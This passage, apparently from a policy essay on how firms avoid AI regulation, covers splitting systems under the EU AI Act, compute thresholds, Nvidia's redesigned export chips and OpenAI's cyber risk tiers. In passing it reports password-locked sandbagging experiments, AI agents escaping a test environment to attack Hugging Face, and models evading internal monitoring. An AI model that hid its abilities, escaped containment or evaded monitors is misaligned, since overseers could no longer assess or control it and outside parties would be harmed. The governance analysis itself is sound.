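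Schnurr treats the second case as fairly straightforward because the employer changes the chatbot's purpose, even if it doesn't change the code. The third case is less certain, because an employer that uses a parser to parse and a summary writer to summarise could argue that it has kept to each tool's purpose. But it has probably developed a new system for its own use, which would make it a provider under the ordinary definition, without relying on Article 25. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

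In the fourth case, the user connects the steps by hand. For example, a recruiter asks an assistant for summaries, pastes them into a new chat and asks for a comparison of skills and degrees. Nobody has configured a hiring system, yet the result may influence the shortlist as much as a scoring tool would. Schnurr warns that a low threshold here would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a higher threshold. The warning is still reasonable, since an employer can hardly carry out a conformity assessment every time a recruiter opens a chatbot. But a high threshold would leave this route open to any employer that prefers not to buy a hiring tool.

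### Parts from different suppliers

When a new provider takes over, the old one must cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the old provider does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

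Every supplier of a general-purpose component has a reason to include that sentence in its terms. An employer that assembles a hiring system anyway would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them. It might abandon the project, which would prevent the displacement, or carry on and avoid asking which tier the system belongs to. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the employer to tell the original supplier what it has done.

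A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and access the provider needs. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no equivalent opt-out, so a supplier that has prohibited high-risk use may still owe some help when a customer builds its tool into a high-risk system. The paragraph exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models, so an employer using an open-source parser can't rely on it to get help from the parser's supplier.

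Separate suppliers can also create risks when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four high-risk systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, under a plan it declared in advance. Its estimates improve for elderly patients, but the scores now mean something slightly different from those the second vendor used to test the alarm system, which may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Each vendor could still honestly report that its own product is in order.

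Using the same general-purpose model doesn't by itself make two products one system, because the Commission's test concerns their purpose and joint output. A hiring tool and a translation tool can run on the same model and remain separate. But if the parser, the scorer and the summary writer share a model, a new version of it can change all three at once. They may also share its mistakes. If the model misinterprets a foreign degree when parsing a CV, it may do so again in the summary, so the recruiter would see no contradiction to alert her.

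A chatbot sold for almost any purpose may itself be high-risk, so most suppliers will presumably exclude high-risk uses consistently. An employer that builds a hiring tool on the chatbot then takes on the provider's duties, though it knows much less about the model than the supplier does.

### Peat bogs and bank deposits

EU environmental law has dealt with splitting for decades. A directive requires an assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland exempted peat extraction on sites smaller than 50 hectares, so ten neighbouring sites of 45 hectares could have covered 450 hectares of bog without an assessment. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the leading case, the EU's Court of Justice held that splitting projects must not defeat the directive's purpose. A country can't set size limits that exempt projects whose combined effects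 are likely to be significant. The Court didn't need to find that anyone had divided a bog to avoid an assessment.

American law on bank deposits depends on intent instead. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law prohibits customers from structuring, which means breaking up a transaction to avoid the report. The leading Supreme Court case is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay part of it. After learning about the reporting rule, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Court overturned his conviction because the jury could convict him without finding that he knew structuring was illegal.

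Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove that the customer knew about the reporting duty and split the cash to evade it. Someone who divides $27,000 into three deposits to avoid a report commits an offence even if he earned the money honestly, but a shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every evening does not, whatever the monthly total.

The EU's whole-system rule resembles the environmental one. An authority would have to prove that the parts work together and that their joint purpose or output materially influences decisions about individuals in a listed use. The word "intended" refers to what the system is for, so the authority doesn't have to show why the vendor divided it. This is the right choice for software. Engineers routinely build products in separate parts so they can test and replace them, so under a test of intent almost every vendor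 would have an innocent explanation, often a true one.

Intent matters when the authority considers a fine, as it does for a wrongly claimed exemption. The authority then needs much the same kind of evidence as an American prosecutor.

The peat case also gives the draft some legal support. Article 6 of the AI Act doesn't mention splitting, and the guidelines aren't binding, but the court that inferred a rule against splitting from the purpose of the environmental directive would also make the final ruling on how to interpret the AI Act. The parallel isn't exact, because the peat case was against a government. Companies can face large fines under the AI Act and could argue that they deserve clearer warning.

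### Proving that the parts belong together

Planning authorities can map neighbouring peat sites, and American banks must add up a customer's same-day cash deposits if they know about them. Nobody has a similar combined view of software from several suppliers. If the parser's maker claims the exemption, it must register the parser in the EU database, but the entry need not name the scorer that a customer later connects to the parser.

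An authority that gains access to a product could give recruiters the same 200 applications with and without the product's output and compare their shortlists. This would show how much the whole product influences decisions. The authority could then switch off one part at a time. If the shortlist stays the same without the scheduler, the scheduler is probably separable. Switching off the parser would stop the scorer from working, which is good evidence that the two belong together.

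A provider could also spread a change to a high-risk system over a dozen updates that each look minor. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, and splitting the change might avoid one. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether such updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges the extra compliance burden. This would apply the reasoning of the peat case to a system's history. The check would not detect a change of tier, since the system is high-risk throughout, but it would make the reassessment harder to avoid.

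An authority looking for evidence of intent would do best to compare the product with its earlier versions. Suppose a vendor sold a single ranking tool in 2026 and in 2028 sells the same customers three "independent" tools, at one price and with a ready-made connection between them. The vendor would struggle to give an engineering reason for the split. A vendor whose product had separate parts from the start would have a good answer to the charge of circumvention, but its product would still be high-risk.

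## Compute thresholds for AI models and performance limits for exported chips

The EU and California place extra duties on AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the United States restricts exports of chips above set levels of performance. These thresholds give companies an exact number to stay under, as in France, where firms bunched just below a 50-employee threshold. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the American limits and said so publicly. No developer is known to have sized an AI model to stay below a compute threshold, though outsiders would find that much harder to spot.

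### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a standard language model, a good estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula, but also let developers multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

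The first two models in the table are about the size of two that Meta released in 2024, and the third is hypothetical.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

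The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the EU threshold. Someone who counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the wrong tier.

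### What happens above the EU's line

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and so classifies it as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties also apply to open-source models.

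A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. The provider may learn this before training starts, because companies plan their compute in advance. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

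A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the European Commission. It has to show, for example with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is exceptional and doesn't pose systemic risk. Good safeguards don't count as evidence of this, because the Commission considers them a way of managing the risk. The provider's duties still apply while the Commission decides.

The comparison with "the most advanced models" changes as AI improves. A company that released a model like the 405-billion-parameter one today would have a decent case that the model falls short of them, because the leading models are now far more capable than those of 2024.

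The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The panel's members started in June 2026 and have contributed questions to the EU's inquiries about loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

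The 10²⁵ compute threshold is imprecise because a provider's estimate has to be accurate only to within 30%, in its own best judgement. A company could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations for a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵, which would put the model below the threshold.

### When another firm modifies the model

If a provider keeps training its own model, the extra compute counts towards the same total. Another firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or training on another 5.2 trillion tokens. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below these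 limits, according to its *General FAQ*.

Two unrelated firms can together push a model past the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without either having to notify the Commission. Suppose one firm trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁵. On the usual criteria, neither has to notify, because the first firm stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute. A company can't exploit this by hiring a contractor, because work done on the provider's behalf counts as the provider's own. The Commission could also designate the combined model as posing systemic risk.

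A more serious weakness is that the compute used for a modification is a poor measure of its danger. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission describes the one-third rule as only "indicative" and bases the actual test on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a firm that makes a small, dangerous change will probably check only whether its compute is below the one-third threshold.

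### California's two tests

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes compute the developer uses for fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

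The heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

Because affiliates' revenue counts, a developer gains nothing by splitting into several companies. But a new company with wealthy investors could train a very large model before it earned $500 million, and would then have only the lighter duties. This wouldn't be avoidance, since the company would fit the exemption, but its low revenue wouldn't make the model any less dangerous.

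SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. A state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to make any change.

### What the count misses

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and three common techniques make it rougher.

The first is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Suppose the 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, requires another 7.2 × 10²³. The total is about 1.5 × 10²⁴, far below the EU threshold. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training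 data, even data the developer discards, but not the compute that trained the larger model. Including it would put the small model at about 4 × 10²⁵.

Leaving it out is defensible, because a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from. But the omission lets a small model inherit abilities that took far more compute to create.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, can add a lot of capability for little compute. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 this way. It reports that this training took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3, and raised the score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 39% to 80%. Both the EU and California count compute used for reinforcement learning, but an increase of about 5% doesn't reflect how much better the model became at mathematics.

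The third difficulty is that neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer, because it happens after training. A model can often do better if it works for longer or makes many attempts, and some of R1's improvement came from reasoning at length before it answered. A customer could therefore get better performance from a model than its developer saw when classifying it.

Yew and colleagues suggest that firms might use small or distilled models to stay below the EU's compute threshold, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can easily measure the total compute. They call this "FLOP-gaming", after the floating-point operations in which the Act measures compute. These are hypotheses, and each technique also has ordinary commercial uses.

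### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate whether a model will cross one before they train it, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. The Commission considers it the most suitable measure for now, but admits it is imperfect.

Capability tests are also easier to manipulate. Yew and colleagues warn that developers could choose benchmarks on which their models do poorly, or train a model to underperform on purpose. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to show different levels of ability depending on whether the prompt contained a password. A developer can lie about its compute too, but its chip purchases and electricity use are harder to hide than a model's abilities.

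Compute thresholds are easiest to defend when they only decide which models get a closer look. The EU's approach is fairly close to this, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. But the duties on a designated model start only when the provider learns of the decision, and by then the model may have been in use for months. California relies much more heavily on its threshold.

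Compute thresholds also need updating. In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but the Commission doesn't appear to have changed the threshold by late November.

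Raising the compute threshold would exempt models that no longer stand out, but it would still miss small models that are more capable than their compute suggests. To cover those, regulators would need to designate them or apply a second test.

### Has anyone trained less to stay below a line?

There is no documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below the EU's compute threshold, and a model below it is not evidence of such intent. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 was below the threshold, but Meta had already released a model of that size in July 2023, months before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. Meta also released a 405-billion-parameter model alongside the 2024 model, using almost four times the threshold amount of compute to train it.

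DeepSeek-V3 was also well below the threshold, for reasons that had little to do with EU rules. DeepSeek had limited access to advanced chips and designed the model to use them efficiently. More generally, models can drop out of the stricter tier as methods improve, without anyone trying to avoid it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ two years later.

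The incentive to stay below the threshold also differs between developers. A leading company would have to give up so much compute that its model would no longer compete, so its switching cost (S in the earlier inequality) would be enormous. A company planning a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get under the threshold by cutting its training data by a tenth, and might lose very little. Researchers looking for avoidance should therefore concentrate on models near the threshold.

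The EU's AI Office could do this better than outsiders. Providers of most general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers their computational resources, which the office can request. An unusual number of models just below 10²⁵, with no similar cluster among models that aren't sold in the EU, would be good evidence of bunching. Internal planning documents would be better evidence, because they could show that a developer shortened a planned training run to stay below the threshold.

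### Nvidia's redesigned chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions covered chips that had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

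Because a chip had to reach both limits, lowering either one was enough. Nvidia lowered the link speed and left the performance score alone.

| Chip | Performance score | Link speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
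| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |

Nvidia confirmed the A800 in November 2022 and said it met the government's test and could not be reprogrammed to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in March 2023. Slower links between chips matter when thousands of them train one model, because they spend more time waiting for data. But engineers can work around much of the delay, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

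This was regulatory arbitrage, which Nvidia did lawfully and in the open. Whether it was avoision depends on what the rule was for. If the rule was meant only to make very large computing clusters less efficient, the H800's slower links partly achieved that. But the chip largely defeated the rule if the aim was to keep China from training leading models.

Nvidia could reduce its chips' link speed without losing much because its customers cared more about raw performance. Training a model with less compute usually makes it worse in ways that customers care about. This may be one reason why redesigned chips appeared within weeks, while nobody has found a model whose training was cut back to stay under a compute threshold.

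The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under the controls. It also covered chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, which made it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. Exporters had to notify the government about chips in a less strict band below that.

Nvidia's sales suggest that the first rule displaced a lot of business and the second stopped much of it. China and other affected countries provided 20–25% of the company's data-centre revenue in recent quarters, or roughly $3 billion in the last quarter before the new rule took effect. In the next quarter, China's share fell to around 5%, or about $1 billion. These figures aren't enough to calculate a displacement rate, because some Chinese buyers may have stocked up early and the figures exclude smuggled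 chips and computing power rented abroad.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits. Its score of 2,368 was just under 2,400, where the less strict band began for chips of its density. It had fast links and more memory bandwidth than the H100, which made it good at running models already trained on other chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned that she would control any chip redesigned around a limit "the very next day". But the government did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025, when it did so because of the chip's memory and link speeds.

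The government agreed that summer to license the H20 again, and in December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department considers applications case by case if the chip has a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions without redesign, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

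## AI companies' own risk tiers and restricted cyber models

Companies that develop the most capable AI models write many of their own limits and decide when a model has reached one, whereas Nvidia had to design its chips around limits set by the US government. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given the AI companies' decisions legal weight by requiring large developers above its compute threshold to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February, OpenAI released a model that led to what may become the law's first test.

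AI companies also reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers they have vetted, but anyone they turn away can look for another model.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

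OpenAI applied its High tier to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had High capability. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, partly because the simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks.

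Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of that tier's safeguards. These safeguards are meant to prevent misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI broke SB 53 and could face millions of dollars in penalties. The company said it was confident that it had complied.

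The argument is about one table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", which presumably means widespread use inside the company. The risk column describes a model that could get past OpenAI's own security and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

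OpenAI reads the two columns together, requiring the safeguards only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

### Which reading fits the text

Calvin has the stronger argument from the literal text. OpenAI wrote conditions into the safeguards column, such as "before external deployment", but none about autonomy. The framework's separate entry for long-range autonomy also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has High capability in any tracked field. If the cyber rule applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that entry.

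The table's apparent purpose gives OpenAI's reading some support. Unlike High capability in biology, High capability in hacking triggers misalignment safeguards, and the only reason in the table for this is the danger of an autonomous model that evades the company's controls. A model that needs a person to direct each step is much less likely to do that. Still, a company can sensibly apply a safeguard more broadly than the danger requires, especially if it can't measure that danger well.

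The two readings differ less than they first appear to, because an appendix lists several ways to meet the misalignment standard, including showing that the model can't act autonomously. OpenAI could have complied with the Midas Project's reading by showing this for GPT-5.3-Codex, while under its own reading it didn't have to show anything unless the model had long-range autonomy. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a model is autonomous.

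OpenAI acknowledged that in February it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests and that the company's experts agreed. But a US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This isn't the same as carrying out an attack without direction, and the model's failures in Irregular's test are evidence against long-range autonomy. Overall, the evidence neither shows that the model had this ability nor convincingly rules it out.

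OpenAI therefore assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't firmly rule that out either.

OpenAI's existing safeguards probably didn't meet the stricter reading. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but not in real time, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal risks. It could perhaps have argued that its internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define, but it doesn't seem to have relied on this argument.

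OpenAI probably fell short of its published text. That shortfall is weaker evidence of avoision, because a company trying to escape the High tier could have rated the model below High, and OpenAI's own evidence could have justified a lower rating. But OpenAI announced its narrower reading of the rule only when it released the model, and by then following the broader reading would have been burdensome. 2025 drafts of the framework could show whether OpenAI had always meant the rule to depend on autonomy.

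### No ruling, and a second framework

There is no known official decision on the dispute. In February the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's first page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

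By then, OpenAI was presenting a different document as its framework under SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. Its second cyber tier has almost the same definition as the High threshold, but no rule ties misalignment safeguards to it. OpenAI still uses the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the Midas Project complained about the disputed table today, OpenAI could reply that the table isn't in the document that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

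This resembles relabelling, since a model with the same abilities now comes with a lighter legal commitment. An innocent explanation is that the new document serves both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and California's law, and adds separate tiers for loss of control. The new document also does not free OpenAI from everything it promised elsewhere, because SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about compliance too.

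The new framework soon led to a similar complaint. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little of companies because they can choose their own plans and change them as needed. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for making modest ones, it gives them a reason to promise less. The California State Assembly's own analysis calls the approach "very light-touch". OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

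OpenAI's practice has since moved towards the reading it rejected. In August it said it now required monitoring of any reinforcement learning or evaluation that gave tools to a model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated High for cybersecurity. This requirement applies whether or not OpenAI finds that a model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also describes a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework with the promised clarification by early December.

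The next tier up, "Critical", has a similar problem. If a model reaches this level for cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out this level for its forthcoming model, Astra. It paused the work that didn't meet its new security requirements but continued some training and evaluation. This complied with the framework only if the new requirements counted as adequate safeguards, which OpenAI also decided. In September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

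### How companies restrict cyber capability

Security workers and criminals often need the same knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw in a bank's software may plan to repair it or exploit it, so an AI company can't simply refuse every request about hacking. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sorted requests into three groups.

| Kind of request | Examples | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual-use | Educational or routine security work | The model helps fully |
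| High-risk dual-use | Using agents to look for vulnerabilities, or scanning on a large scale | Logged-in users have access under monitoring, but frequent users must verify their identity |
| Harmful | Making working malware, or stealing login details | The model refuses |

Frequent users of high-risk functions verify their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It covers work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. OpenAI still monitors members and can revoke their access. It also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reported.

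OpenAI's monitoring system sends some high-risk requests to a less capable model. A weaker answer may be good enough for a user with an ordinary question, and she then stays on a service that OpenAI can monitor. An outright refusal would give her more reason to leave. But rerouting does little to keep someone whose work requires the stronger model.

The company has since added more levels. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Approval for an access level called Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product. Specialist models require separate approval for Daybreak Red. Narrow approvals make misuse easier to contain, but they mean more paperwork for security consultants who change projects often.

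### Open models and resold access

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

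Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers. The developers of these models can't check who uses them or withdraw access afterwards. An attacker who runs one privately leaves no record with an AI company.

Resold access is different because the requests still go to the company that runs the model. The company may still catch an attack through monitoring, but it has vetted someone other than the actual user, or no one at all. A study that counted every request to a commercial model as governed would miss this kind of displacement.

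A developer of open-weight models can try to limit a model's hacking ability before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain. Much of the rest probably came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

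Kimi also shows that a less governed tier can have some safeguards. Someone who switches to that tier from a restricted commercial model avoids the monitoring but doesn't necessarily get a model trained for cyberattacks. One test score can't show how much harm the filtering prevents, since a small loss of skill might stop many attacks or hardly any.

### Did the restrictions push attackers there?

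The British statement shows that attackers use less governed routes, but not that they moved there from stricter ones. Because open models are cheap and leave fewer records, they would attract criminals even if commercial models had no special cyber tier. Someone might also buy resold access because it is cheaper, or because the company doesn't offer its service in their country.

The timing doesn't show whether stricter safeguards caused the rise. OpenAI introduced its High cyber safeguards in February, seven months before the rise began. It announced stronger safeguards for Astra on 1 September, which is closer to the start of the rise, but open models were also improving throughout the year. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't explain the start of the rise, because Moonshot did not release the weights until 4 November (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

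Better open models make switching easier for attackers. In the earlier inequality, C > S + p × F, S is the burden of switching, which includes the attacks that fail because the substitute is weaker. When open models are far behind, S is high and restricting the best model may stop an attack altogether. As open models catch up, S falls and the same restriction leads more attackers to switch.

A better test would use data from hosting companies that run both commercial and open models. If hacking requests to open models rose after a commercial developer tightened its cyber rules, but other programming requests did not, the restriction would be a likely cause. The test would work best if the developer applied the new rules in some countries before others. It would miss attackers who run models on their own machines, so it would probably underestimate displacement.

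Cyber restrictions may therefore displace some users, but the rate is unknown. It is probably higher among determined attackers than among people who try a hacking request out of curiosity.

Even a high rate of circumvention might not defeat the restrictions. OpenAI expected powerful cyber capabilities to spread quickly and saw helping defenders as the more important task in the medium term. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for a brief "defender's window" in which security teams can repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. If restrictions delayed attackers by six months, the delay would do some good only if companies used it to fix their software.

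Less careful competitors can also weaken the strict tier. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The condition on overall risk makes sense for one company at a time, but if several companies reasoned this way, each could lower its safeguards in response to the last.

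### Legitimate security workers

Legitimate security workers may have more reason than attackers to move elsewhere, because the restrictions interrupt their paid work. OpenAI tested its monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline ones. Only 24.1% of the AI responses it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful, and the rest were false alarms. OpenAI had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. The figure doesn't apply to everyday traffic, which contains many easier cases but also far fewer harmful ones.

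OpenAI says in its current guidance that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger its safeguards, though it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. It may temporarily revoke a customer's access, and if a firm doesn't give each user a separate identifier, all of its users can lose access. Customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends, but a penetration tester with a tight deadline might not wait.

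Users may also switch for confidentiality. Joining Trusted Access doesn't automatically stop OpenAI from retaining data, and a consultant may have promised a client that details of its weaknesses will never leave her own computers. An open model run on those computers would suit her even if OpenAI approved every request, so her use of one wouldn't be evidence that the restrictions made her switch.

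No published figures appear to exist on how many security workers have lost access, failed vetting or moved to open models. OpenAI could partly fill this gap by reporting how many suspensions it reverses and how many of those customers return. Researchers would have to ask the others where they went. They would also have to ask programmers outside security, because many of those programmers may be trying open models for reasons unrelated to cyber restrictions.
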